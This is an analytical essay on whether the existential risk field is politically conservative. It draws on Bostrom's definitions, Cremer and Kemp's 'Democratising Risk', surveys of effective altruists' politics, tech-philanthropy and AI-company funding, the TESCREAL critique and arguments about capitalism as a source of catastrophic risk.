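# Is the existential risk field politically conservative? Critiques over capitalism, militarism and radical politics

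## What is the existential risk field, and in what senses could it be conservative?

The existential risk field studies how humanity could die out or suffer a disaster from which it would never recover, and how to prevent it. Its founding paper was published in 2002, and its researchers work in a handful of university centres, charities and think tanks, mostly in Britain and the United States. They study risks including nuclear war, engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence, climate change and asteroid impacts. Philanthropists pay for much of the work, and several of the best-known donors made their money in technology.

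Critics have called the existential risk field politically conservative. Many of them mean that its researchers can imagine replacing the human species but not the corporation, the market or the army. The label otherwise seems odd for a field whose founding texts look forward to posthuman minds and the settlement of distant galaxies. Whether the criticism is fair depends on which researchers and which meaning of "conservative" the critics have in mind, and also on how the field defines its subject.

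### What counts as an existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described risks by their scope (how many people they threaten), intensity (how badly they would hurt each person) and probability. He used the first two to sort risks into six categories. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be "endurable" or "terminal", depending on whether the victims can recover. For example, a stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, with a bad outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

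The word "permanently" does the most to narrow the definition. Bostrom classed moderate global warming, a worldwide recession and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable risks because humanity could eventually recover from them, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable. He also did not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as an existential risk, nor genocide, which he classed as local and terminal.

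"Global catastrophic risk" is a wider term than "existential risk", covering harm on a worldwide scale whether or not humanity would recover. Researchers disagree about how severe the harm must be. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field by two of its own researchers, collects several definitions, from serious damage to human well-being worldwide to the death of about a tenth of the global population. A famine that killed a billion people would be a central case for someone studying global catastrophes, but would matter to someone studying only existential risk mainly because it might start something irreversible.

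In 2013 Bostrom restated his definition. An existential risk now threatened either premature extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", where "its" refers to intelligent life from Earth. He also sorted the risks by their relation to technological maturity, his term for the highest feasible level of "economic productivity and control over nature". Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, a critique from inside the field, summarise the four classes:

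- Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Humanity survives but never gets there, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing or levels off.
- Humanity gets there in a form so flawed that nothing can put it right.
- Humanity gets there and later goes to ruin, before it has realised its full potential.

The classes correspond roughly to what Bostrom called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers in 2002. Each is defined in relation to technological maturity. So if people lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technical progress, their history would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction through nuclear war would. Cremer and Kemp find this hard to accept.

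Two outcomes can share a category without being equally bad, and Cremer and Kemp are a little quick to infer one from the other. But Bostrom also proposed a rule of thumb, "Maxipok", under which altruists should maximise the probability of any outcome that avoids existential disaster. That rule does treat everything in the category alike, so the objection applies more strongly to the rule than to the definition.

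In a more obviously political passage of the 2002 paper, Bostrom imagined one possible crunch in which a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, halts progress, and uses surveillance or mind control to protect its government from revolt. Although it is easy to read this as suspicion of green politics, he also feared technologists, and listed as a shriek a repressive world regime set up by whoever controlled the first superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human). He thought crunches much less probable than bangs and did not want them to dominate anybody's planning.

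Neither definition mentions markets or private property, and plenty of socialists have wanted the greatest possible productivity and control over nature, as some still do. However, Bostrom's typology includes the view that technical power should keep rising until it reaches the limits of physics, so anyone who wants humanity to stop earlier, deliberately and permanently, disagrees with the field from the start.

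### Three waves

Fear of human extinction is older than the existential risk field, and people with differing politics have shared it from the start. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and ten years later Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In 1972 the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, economists and officials, published *The Limits to Growth*, which modelled population, consumption and pollution together and concluded that growth on current trends would reach the planet's limits within a century. Beard and Torres report that many of these scientists wanted a world government, or at least much more state involvement in markets and research. They also describe popular environmental books of the 1940s as full of racial prejudice and colonial concern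 for the survival of "the West".

Beard and Torres divide the field proper into three waves. They do not claim that each wave replaced the one before, and they note that many scholars have passed through more than one.

The first wave began with Bostrom's 2002 paper and rested on two moral views. One was total utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, so adding happy people makes a world better. The other was transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They took the causes of disaster one at a time, traced the path from trigger to disaster, and looked for a way to remove the trigger.

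Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, brought the field money and people. It took shape around 2009, when the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Effective altruists compare causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are. At first this led them to focus on malaria and other diseases of poverty. Some later reasoned that because most people who will ever live are not yet born, anyone who wants to help the most people should work on the future. This is longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism holds that it is the overriding one.

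The reasoning uses expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity never leaves Earth. On that estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point has an expected gain of 100 million lives. Estimates that include simulated minds across the local supercluster of galaxies reach 10^38 lives per century, so even a tiny reduction in risk would outweigh almost any present good. However, the calculation assumes that humanity also survives all later dangers and that the future lives are worth living.

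During this second wave, technology donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into the field, above all through the foundation known in 2021 as Open Philanthropy. Effective altruists gave money or staff to new institutes: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (2012), the Future of Life Institute (2014), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (2018). The movement also changed how the field defined its subject. In 2015 Ord and his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed defining an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large fraction of expected value. This definition no longer refers to technological maturity or to any particular account of what is valuable.

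The third wave developed where the field overlapped with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its members study whole systems and mostly avoid utilitarian calculations. Their most useful tool is a three-way distinction that Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, scholars of disaster law and policy at Copenhagen, borrowed from disaster studies. A hazard is the harmful event, vulnerability is the set of weaknesses that let it do harm, and exposure is who or what is in its path. A supervolcanic eruption, for example, is a hazard. Its dust dims the sun over every continent, which exposes nearly everybody's food supply. How many people then starve depends on vulnerabilities such as the world's reliance on a few crops and trade routes, and some people's inability to pay when prices rise.

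Researchers who consider vulnerability, and not only how to stop hazards such as an eruption or a virus, soon have to ask about food markets and health systems and who controls them. Liu, Lauta and Maas add that past civilisations have fallen to small shocks because they were already fragile, so humanity could in principle perish without any single hazard big enough to kill it. Much of the complaint that the field neglects politics is that it has studied hazards and left the other parts of risk, such as vulnerability, to others.

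Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, made the point more bluntly by dividing risks into "sexy" and "unsexy". Sexy risks, such as a rogue superintelligence, strike suddenly, fit neatly into a discipline and appeal to our pride in human ingenuity. Unsexy risks, such as soil erosion and scarce fresh water, build up slowly, and she attributes them to population and economic growth.

Beard and Torres's account stops at 2020, when they judged that a large portion of the field's scholars, perhaps a significant majority, were effective altruists with longtermist convictions. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and the institute shut on 16 April 2024. The first wave thereby lost its academic home. The Cambridge centre, which did much to start the third wave, continues under its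 old name as one of three centres in the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in November 2023. According to the Oxford statement, AI companies and government agencies have taken up the institute's old questions, so a critic who reads only the philosophers now misses a good part of the field.

### The techno-utopian approach

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Oxford institute and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre when they published *Democratising Risk*. They argue that no one should rely on the field's founding outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach, because its morals are too unrepresentative, its methods too weak and its policies too risky. The approach rests on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Together, these imply that a technologically mature future could hold enormous value, that losing it would be an existential catastrophe,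 and that humanity has an overwhelming duty to secure it, if necessary by exceptional measures.

Cremer and Kemp call this an "ideal type", a model of the essential features of something that varies in real life, as one can speak of capitalism in general although no two capitalist countries are the same. Their critique can therefore stand even if a particular author is not a transhumanist, but it is weaker against individuals, because showing that the model is objectionable does not show that a given researcher fits it. Beard and Torres say that effective altruism had no prior commitment to transhumanism, and that longtermists can apply their argument to whatever they value, including art or science. Cremer and Kemp reply that many moral theories give reasons to fear extinction but few give reasons for strong longtermism, and that the non-utilitarian case for it is so far weak. These positions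 are compatible, and the full three-pillar model describes the first wave well and the second wave in part.

To gauge how dominant this vision is, Cremer and Kemp compared citations up to May 2021. They counted 1,046 for Bostrom's two papers of 2002 and 2013, against 24 for the 2018 paper by Liu and his colleagues. Bostrom's papers had a long head start, and Cremer and Kemp themselves call the comparison imperfect. Their other evidence seems stronger. The field's best-selling books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*, contain much of the vision, and a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy shared much of it.

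None of this is conservative in the everyday sense. Transhumanists even call their opponents' view "bio-conservatism". But techno-utopian premises can indirectly support the status quo. If nearly all value lies in a technologically mature future, then an injustice that does not threaten this future matters little, and whatever drives technical progress now matters a great deal. If the present economy is itself a main source of the danger, however, the same premises imply that it must change urgently. A strong longtermist convinced that capitalism makes extinction likelier would have a better reason to oppose it than most socialists do. Whether longtermism favours the status quo therefore depends largely on whether the present economy increases the risk of extinction, which cannot be answered from the moral theory alone.

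### Four meanings of "conservative"

In the plainest sense, the field is conservative if its members hold conservative political views. Surveys could settle this by asking researchers and effective altruists how they place themselves politically, how they vote and where their political donations go. A sample well to the right of comparable academics or graduates would support the charge, and one on the left would refute it. Critics sometimes offer demographic evidence instead. Cremer and Kemp cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, which found that 90% were men and the median age was in the early thirties. These figures show that the group was demographically narrow, but not how its members voted.

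The field could be conservative in the sense that its work takes capitalism as given. Someone on the left can still write this way, so the evidence has to come from what researchers write. Papers that explain an arms race between AI companies without mentioning profit, or that propose only remedies that leave ownership unchanged, would support the charge. Work that treats the economic system as changeable would count against it. So, in a way, would an open argument that markets and growth make people safer, because even if that argument is wrong, it addresses the question. Mere mentions should count for little. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, an early theorist of longtermism, listed "improving our political system" alongside better parenting among the ways to help the far future, but a phrase like that is easy to include. Silence is harder to interpret, because a small field told to look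 for neglected problems may leave capitalism alone simply because thousands of economists and sociologists already study it.

The field could also be conservative in preferring order and state power, which can be judged from its policy proposals. Calls for mass surveillance, secrecy or emergency powers support the charge, especially where a milder measure would have worked. Critics usually begin with Bostrom's later "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that some future technology could devastate civilisation unless states police and govern far more closely. Proposals for disarmament or citizens' deliberation count against the charge, as does the field's long-standing fear of a permanent world tyranny. Support for strong institutions is not limited to the right, however. Einstein, for example, wanted a supranational body to have sole authority over nuclear weapons. Policy proposals could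 therefore show that the field is authoritarian without showing that it is conservative, which also depends on whose order the strong state is meant to protect.

The last sense in which the field could be conservative is that it serves its funders. Billionaires' funding of the research shows that they could shape it. To show that they do, a critic would need evidence such as projects that researchers dropped, conclusions they softened, or topics that changed when the donors' interests did. Beard and Torres raise only the possibility that scholars have censored their own criticism of effective altruism for fear of losing resources. Funded work that costs the donors money, such as a call to restrict the technology behind their fortunes, would be good evidence against this charge. Donors and researchers may also agree because donors choose people who already share their views. In that case,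 the field would still lean toward the donors' views, even though no researcher had changed their work to please them.

A field could be conservative in one of these senses without being conservative in the others. For example, a libertarian researcher may take the market for granted but strongly oppose the surveillance state, and a social democrat funded by a billionaire may want that funder strictly regulated.

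### Who the critics are

The field's critics come from several traditions. Marxists object that it leaves out capital and class. Post-growth economists, who would replace rising output as a goal with well-being within environmental limits, object to its faith in growth. Anarchists distrust the states it addresses its advice to. Decolonial critics ask who counts as "humanity", and whether some peoples have already lived through the end of their world. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory* (2021), Schuster and Woods use Hannah Arendt's account of the concentration camps to argue that people who permanently lose their political being have lost their existential condition, and that no political or technical device can permanently rule this out. Critical security scholars study what happens when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival, and worry about the exceptional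 powers that tend to follow.

Reformers inside the field want milder changes. Cremer and Kemp call the study of extinction "vital" but ask their colleagues to separate the study of catastrophe from the ethics of the far future, borrow from modern risk assessment, recruit more widely and subject policy to democratic deliberation. They have not been shut out of the field. In 2024, Beard and Tom Hobson reprinted Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* as the second chapter of their *Anthology of Global Risk*.

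These critics agree that something is missing from the field, but on little else. Many Marxists want economic growth and a state strong enough to plan it, and a post-growth anarchist would object to both. Kuhlemann blames economic growth, as the post-growth economists do, but she also campaigns on population and complains that people resist the regulation of individual freedoms. A decolonial critic will see an old and ugly idea in that. A world authority with the power to close oil companies and AI laboratories would please some of the field's critics on the left and horrify others, and Cremer and Kemp would want to know whether it had been chosen democratically.

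## Who works in the field, who pays for it, and does that shape its politics?

### Political views

Surveys of the people closest to the field find hardly any conservatives. The largest recent one is the effective altruism movement's 2024 survey of its members, which 2,078 people answered. About 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% called themselves libertarians. By contrast, in YouGov's *Political Viewpoint*, a poll of 3,288 adult US citizens in late 2024, 26% placed themselves left of centre and 34% right of it. The comparison is rough because many effective altruists live outside the United States, but the gap is wide.

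Nobody has a complete list of effective altruists, so nobody can check whether the people who answered the survey are typical. The organisers suspect that they missed many of the less committed members. The movement also differs from the existential risk field, since many of its members work on malaria or farm animals rather than extinction.

Nobody seems to have surveyed existential risk researchers as a group. The nearest substitute is AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024). AE Studio, a technology company that does some AI safety research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and about 250 effective altruists who do other work. Roughly 55% of the alignment researchers and 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent. Four alignment researchers and two effective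 altruists called themselves conservative.

The company found its respondents by posting on two websites and promising to give $40 to charity for each of them. One participant later said that he had filled in the form largely for the donation and was not sure he counted as an alignment researcher. The 55% figure is therefore uncertain, but if most of the field were conservative, only an extraordinary sampling bias could have produced just four conservative respondents. The researchers who did not call themselves progressive held a wide mix of views, and many wrote in their own labels. On a questionnaire about moral values, alignment researchers and effective altruists both gave little weight to tradition, but alignment researchers tended to value liberty more.

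The movement shifted slightly towards the centre between 2022 and 2024, as the share on the left shrank and the share on the centre-left grew. Most of the change seems to come from people who stayed and changed their views, or at least how they described them, rather than from leftists quitting after the movement's scandals, as one reader of the results had guessed. The survey team checked this with the respondents it could trace across both years. Of 228 who had called themselves left in 2022, 154 still did in 2024 and 61 had moved to the centre-left. Leftists were about as likely as centrists to be missing from the later survey (77% and 74%).

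In the plainest of the four senses, then, effective altruists are not conservative, and AI safety researchers very probably aren't either. Some people inside the movement complain instead that it leans too far left. One commenter argued that if the skew were in race or sex, many members would treat it as evidence of discrimination.

However, a left-right scale cannot show people's views on private ownership. Many effective altruists are liberals in the philosophical sense, who value markets and property as well as free speech and equality before the law. They may therefore still take capitalism for granted.

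The surveys support much more strongly the complaint that the movement is socially narrow. In 2024, 68.8% of respondents were men, 75% were white and the median age was 31. Of those who named a university, about 30% had attended one of the world's top 25. Among the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, and most were under 30.

### Who pays

Cremer and Kemp listed the field's main sources of money in 2021, and nearly all were technology fortunes. The Future of Life Institute started with $10 million from Elon Musk and later ran a $25 million AI safety programme with support from the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin. Musk also gave to the Oxford institute and sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre, which the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn co-founded.

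The field's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up to give away their fortune. By December 2021 it had granted over $37 million for global catastrophic risks in general, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $196 million for risks from AI, though not all of the AI grants concerned extinction. It had also given $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank.

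Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and the sums have grown enormously. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a small online grant platform keeps up to date, gives estimates for AI safety, now much the richest part of the field. These are some of the main funders:

| Funder | Who is behind it | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $409m | $1bn |
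| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit | $30m | Up to $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | No figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35m | $64m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |

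Adding up all thirteen funders on Manifund's list gives about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough. Some funders pass money to each other, so the list counts some of it twice, and Coefficient's billion covers all kinds of catastrophic risk. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess, because the foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area by November 2026.

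The number of funding organisations has grown faster than the number of independent donors. On these numbers Coefficient's share falls from almost three-quarters to just over half, which seems to be progress towards the wider funding critics have asked for. But Moskovitz also supplies $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and is paying into Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund.

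Several of these donors have also invested in AI companies. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its first large investment round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) among the others. They may not still hold those stakes, but anyone who needs money will find it hard to avoid funders with such ties. FAR.AI, a safety research institute, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the institute's principal supporters. Each of the three is backed by one of those early Anthropic investors.

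Much larger sums may come from Anthropic itself. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish business report from Dagens PS, says that the promises are voluntary, that the founders can withdraw them, and that the company's value fell to a little over $1 trillion within days. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and much of the money may go to global health or animals. Still, a small fraction of the total would exceed everything the field has ever received.

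The donors know that this looks bad. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Some organisations have also set rules to avoid conflicts of interest. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their staff. Coefficient said in October 2026 that when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it will by default give the shares to a malaria charity, so that it gains nothing from policies that favour those companies.

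The recipients' rules vary more. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI laboratories. Transformer, an AI news site whose main funder is Coefficient, reported these policies in March 2026 in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* It found no published policy from FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on donations from AI laboratory employees.

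### Is the field an unrepresentative elite?

Cremer and Kemp argue that the field fits the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an "elite": a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. Most of the field's researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and its donors often also hold advisory posts.

The field's founding moral outlook, total utilitarianism, is also rare. In a survey of philosophers, only 23.6% identified with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcome. Only some consequentialists are utilitarians, and fewer still are total utilitarians.

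That figure proves less than it seems to, because most philosophers would have rejected any moral theory the field adopted. It matches the 2009 PhilPapers survey, in which 25.9% favoured deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and 18.2% favoured virtue ethics. But Cremer and Kemp say that an unpopular theory may be true, and they object to relying on a single unpopular theory when its supporters advise on the fate of everybody else.

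The field's scholars may not make policy themselves, but their ideas had reached policymakers by 2021. The UN Secretary-General had referred to existential risks in a report about the organisation's future, and Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, had cited Toby Ord. A think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was presenting researchers' proposals to the British government. Objections to the field's makeup have grown stronger since then, as AI safety has become a matter for governments.

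Effective altruists often reply that people with very different morals can reach the same priorities. Someone who cares only about people now alive has good reason to prevent a pandemic that might kill them, and so does a Kantian or a Catholic. Cremer and Kemp accept that this is true of preventing extinction but not of strong longtermism. They seem to be right, because people who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree about how much of a health budget to spend on preventing it.

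Another reply is that a specialised field need not mirror the public. This is a good answer for estimating probabilities, since the chance of an eruption does not depend on how volcanologists vote, although a narrow group may still overlook dangers that other people would notice. But expertise about volcanoes or viruses gives nobody special authority to decide which futures count as disasters or what people should give up to avoid them. Cremer and Kemp therefore want the public to deliberate on these choices, for example in citizens' assemblies.

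One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, objected that they never mention how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. To a longtermist, everyone alive today is a tiny, unrepresentative sample of the people whose interests are at stake. This is a difficulty for democracy, but it does not favour the field, whose members are an even smaller sample.

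### Does the money shape the research?

Donors may simply pick people who already agree with them, and many seek out grantees themselves. According to Manifund, Coefficient finds most of its grantees through its own research, Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, Macroscopic does not respond to most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation offers no way to apply for AI safety money. People the grantmakers have never met start at a disadvantage.

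People in the field also have close social ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. Transformer also counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, among those registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco.

BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 small grants totalling about $9 million by November 2026, many to people new to AI safety or biosecurity. The grants probably expand the field more than they diversify it, since applicants must already want to work on the dangers that donors worry about. None of this shows that donors select for party politics. Testing that would require comparing the views of people donors fund with those of people they turn down, and no such comparison seems to exist.

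There is better evidence that donors influence the choice of topics. AE Studio asked effective altruists how promising they found various causes and how they thought other members would answer. Respondents rated global health and animal welfare above AI and existential risk, but predicted that other members would do the reverse. Only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus. Actual spending was closer to their predictions than to their own views. AE Studio suggests that large funders such as Open Philanthropy care more about existential risk than ordinary members do, and that members have mistaken the funders' opinion for that of the movement as a whole.

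This result deserves somewhat less weight because the company had put technical AI safety workers in the other survey. In the movement's own 2024 survey, AI risk and global health shared the top of the list. Still, members' priorities can differ a good deal from what donors fund. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* found that more than a third of members put climate change near the top, while about as many thought it should get little or nothing. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned a climate round of $2 million to $4 million, while its main round, most of which concerned AI, came to $63 million.

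It is less clear that the topics donors fund serve their financial interests. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round, wants to fund speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches, which could cost AI investors a great deal. AE Studio also found that about two-thirds of alignment researchers supported pausing or slowing AI, which would be surprising if AI money determined their opinions.

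Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, has accused Coefficient of refusing her money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She has a stake in the dispute, and a funder can have many reasons to reject a campaign. But Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, and he has acknowledged that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the non-profits that might review its safety claims. A reviewer in that position would find it awkward to conclude that the company should stop.

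In 2021, Cremer and Kemp noticed that researchers who readily called for bans on dangerous biological experiments were reluctant to call for a halt to AI. They suspected that this was because AI is central to the techno-utopian vision. That would explain the reluctance even if donors had no influence.

Researchers might also keep quiet for fear of losing funding. The main evidence for this comes from *Democratising Risk*. When Cremer and Kemp published the paper in December 2021, they described on the Effective Altruism Forum how it came about. They had written 28 versions and shown the paper to more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose because they expected disagreement. Some reviewers were generous and improved the arguments. Others accused them of bad faith, and some tried to stop publication, mainly because they feared it would offend funders. Senior scholars told them privately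 that criticising the movement's central figures could cost people their grants.

The two lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors", and considered publishing anonymously. They wrote that the best predictor of a hostile response was whether a reviewer personally identified with effective altruism. Several members of the movement privately thanked them for making an argument that they would not have dared to make themselves. The post ended with demands that included breaking up the big funding bodies, protecting whistle-blowers and giving ordinary members some control over grants.

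The funders responded quickly. Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, apologised and offered to help pay for critical work. A grantmaker wrote that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions in any of his decisions. Someone replying on behalf of Open Philanthropy said that whoever had warned the authors about funders had not spoken for that organisation. The head of another fund invited critics to apply.

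Other readers thought the paper deserved a harsh reception. One called it poorly argued because it attacked too many things at once and often backed a claim with only a citation or two. He blamed the hostility on its polemical tone, and asked what "tried to prevent" publication meant and whether anyone had threatened to withdraw funding. The post does not settle these questions, and Cremer and Kemp wrote that they did not know whether the fears were justified.

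The same critic also argued that funders had a duty to limit the reach of wrong ideas that would do harm if people believed them. Several others were alarmed, and one said he would be more inclined to believe the authors' complaint if this attitude turned out to be common.

Both accounts can be true. Funders may have no wish to punish critics, and researchers may still censor themselves, because a chilling effect requires only that people expect punishment. The public assurances are good evidence of the funders' intentions in 2021, but they came after two people had taken the risk, and we can't learn from them about papers that other researchers never wrote. On the other hand, the complaint rests on two authors' testimony about private conversations, and the paper was published and widely read.

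More recently, in October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation of a grant to one researcher, citing public statements that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values" of the fund. According to Manifund, the organisation that runs the fund's grant rounds also says it does not want to recommend grants for work likely to inflame and coarsen the public debate about AI. Donors are entitled to such a rule, and most people would refuse to fund someone who advocated violence. But "inflame" is vague, and radical critics of the industry are the most likely to worry about what it covers.

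### The TESCREAL argument

Some critics attribute the agreement between donors and researchers to a shared ideology. Cremer and Kemp say the field's founding outlook echoes the "Californian Ideology", Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron's 1995 name for Silicon Valley's blend of free-market economics and the belief that technology determines history.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who has also written with Beard on the history of the field, take the idea much further. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) they group seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians wanted boundless technological expansion, singularitarians expect machine intelligence to transform the world, and modern cosmists hope to spread intelligent life through space. The rationalists are an online community,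 built largely around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, whose members try to reason better.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a dream of utopia through artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task. They trace this dream to twentieth-century eugenics, since early transhumanists such as the biologist Julian Huxley were also eugenicists. They argue that it drives a race to build such systems, and that the race exploits workers, reproduces prejudice and concentrates power. They treat those who warn of extinction and those who build the technology as two wings of one movement. Both believe that superhuman AI is coming and that people like themselves should steer it.

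Defenders call this guilt by association. Huxley's views on heredity have no bearing on whether an engineered virus could kill billions of people, and people can hold an idea without sharing the motives of those who first held it. People in the bundle also disagree about the most important practical question, since some want to build superhuman AI as fast as possible while Tallinn wants an off-switch. Even effective altruism and longtermism are distinct, since few of the effective altruists whom AE Studio surveyed wanted longtermist causes to come first.

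The objection is strong against the family tree and weaker against the claim about social ties. Musk has paid for research on AI risk and founded an AI company, and a former head of the field's largest funder now works for another. Such ties are a good reason to check who paid for a piece of research and what they stood to gain. They do not show what any particular researcher believes, and a charge of eugenics needs evidence from that researcher's own work.

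## Does the field overlook capitalism as a cause of risk?

By the field's own estimates, nearly all of the danger to humanity comes from people. Ord's best guess, which Cremer and Kemp cite, is that natural hazards such as supervolcanoes have at most a 0.05% chance of wiping out humanity in a century. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind in the next century at one in six. Most of the difference comes from things that particular people build, sell or stockpile, and critics say the field seldom asks who these people are, what they gain and why nobody stops them.

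Critics argue that capitalism, an economy in which private owners compete to invest for profit, is one important cause of catastrophic risk, and that the field neglects it. They also make a stronger claim, that capitalism is the root cause, so anyone who leaves it in place is only treating symptoms. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

### Hazards without makers

Cremer and Kemp complain that most of the field's authors work through a short list of hazards and ask whether each could kill everyone. This leaves out vulnerability and also how people respond to a danger, which can create new dangers. One of their examples is stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying may not look catastrophic in itself, but if a nuclear war or a solar flare knocked out the equipment for long enough, the warming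 it had been masking would happen quickly. The more fossil fuel people had burned in the meantime, the worse that warming would be.

Kemp took the argument further in a 2023 chapter, *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*. He imagines a world in 2075 that has warmed by 4°C. A hurricane hits New York, NATO starts spraying, tensions rise and a nuclear war breaks out. The spraying stops, a modified smallpox virus escapes from an evacuated laboratory, and the survivors cannot rebuild the industry they need. No single hazard kills everyone. Kemp argues that a more equal and cooperative world might have survived the same conditions. He would prefer researchers to estimate the overall risk from a socio-economic system, such as today's "fossil-fuel-driven, globalised, capitalist economy".

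Kemp's story shows how hazards could combine, but because it is fictional, it isn't evidence that equality would have saved anyone. He also admits that nobody has reliable methods for predicting when one crisis will grow into a global catastrophe. Estimating the risk from a whole economic system must be even harder. A list of hazards is crude, but it gives researchers a place to start.

Cremer and Kemp suspect that the habit of listing hazards comes from technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along its own path and society has to adapt. On that view, dangerous inventions are coming anyway, so there is little point in studying the firms and ministries that pay for them. They see a plain version of this belief in Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds that humanity will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities unless technological development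 stops. The political scientist Allan Dafoe's "military-economic adaptationism" is a subtler version. It holds that military and economic competition favours those who adopt powerful technologies, so somebody will almost certainly build anything that gives a strong strategic advantage.

Cremer and Kemp reply with examples from history. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon season to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention banned hostile uses of environmental modification and seems to have curtailed further research. People used glass and steam engines in ceremonies for centuries before putting them to practical use. Early in the industrial revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines. According to Cremer and Kemp, factory owners switched to steam because they could put the engines in towns, where they could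 hire plenty of desperate people.

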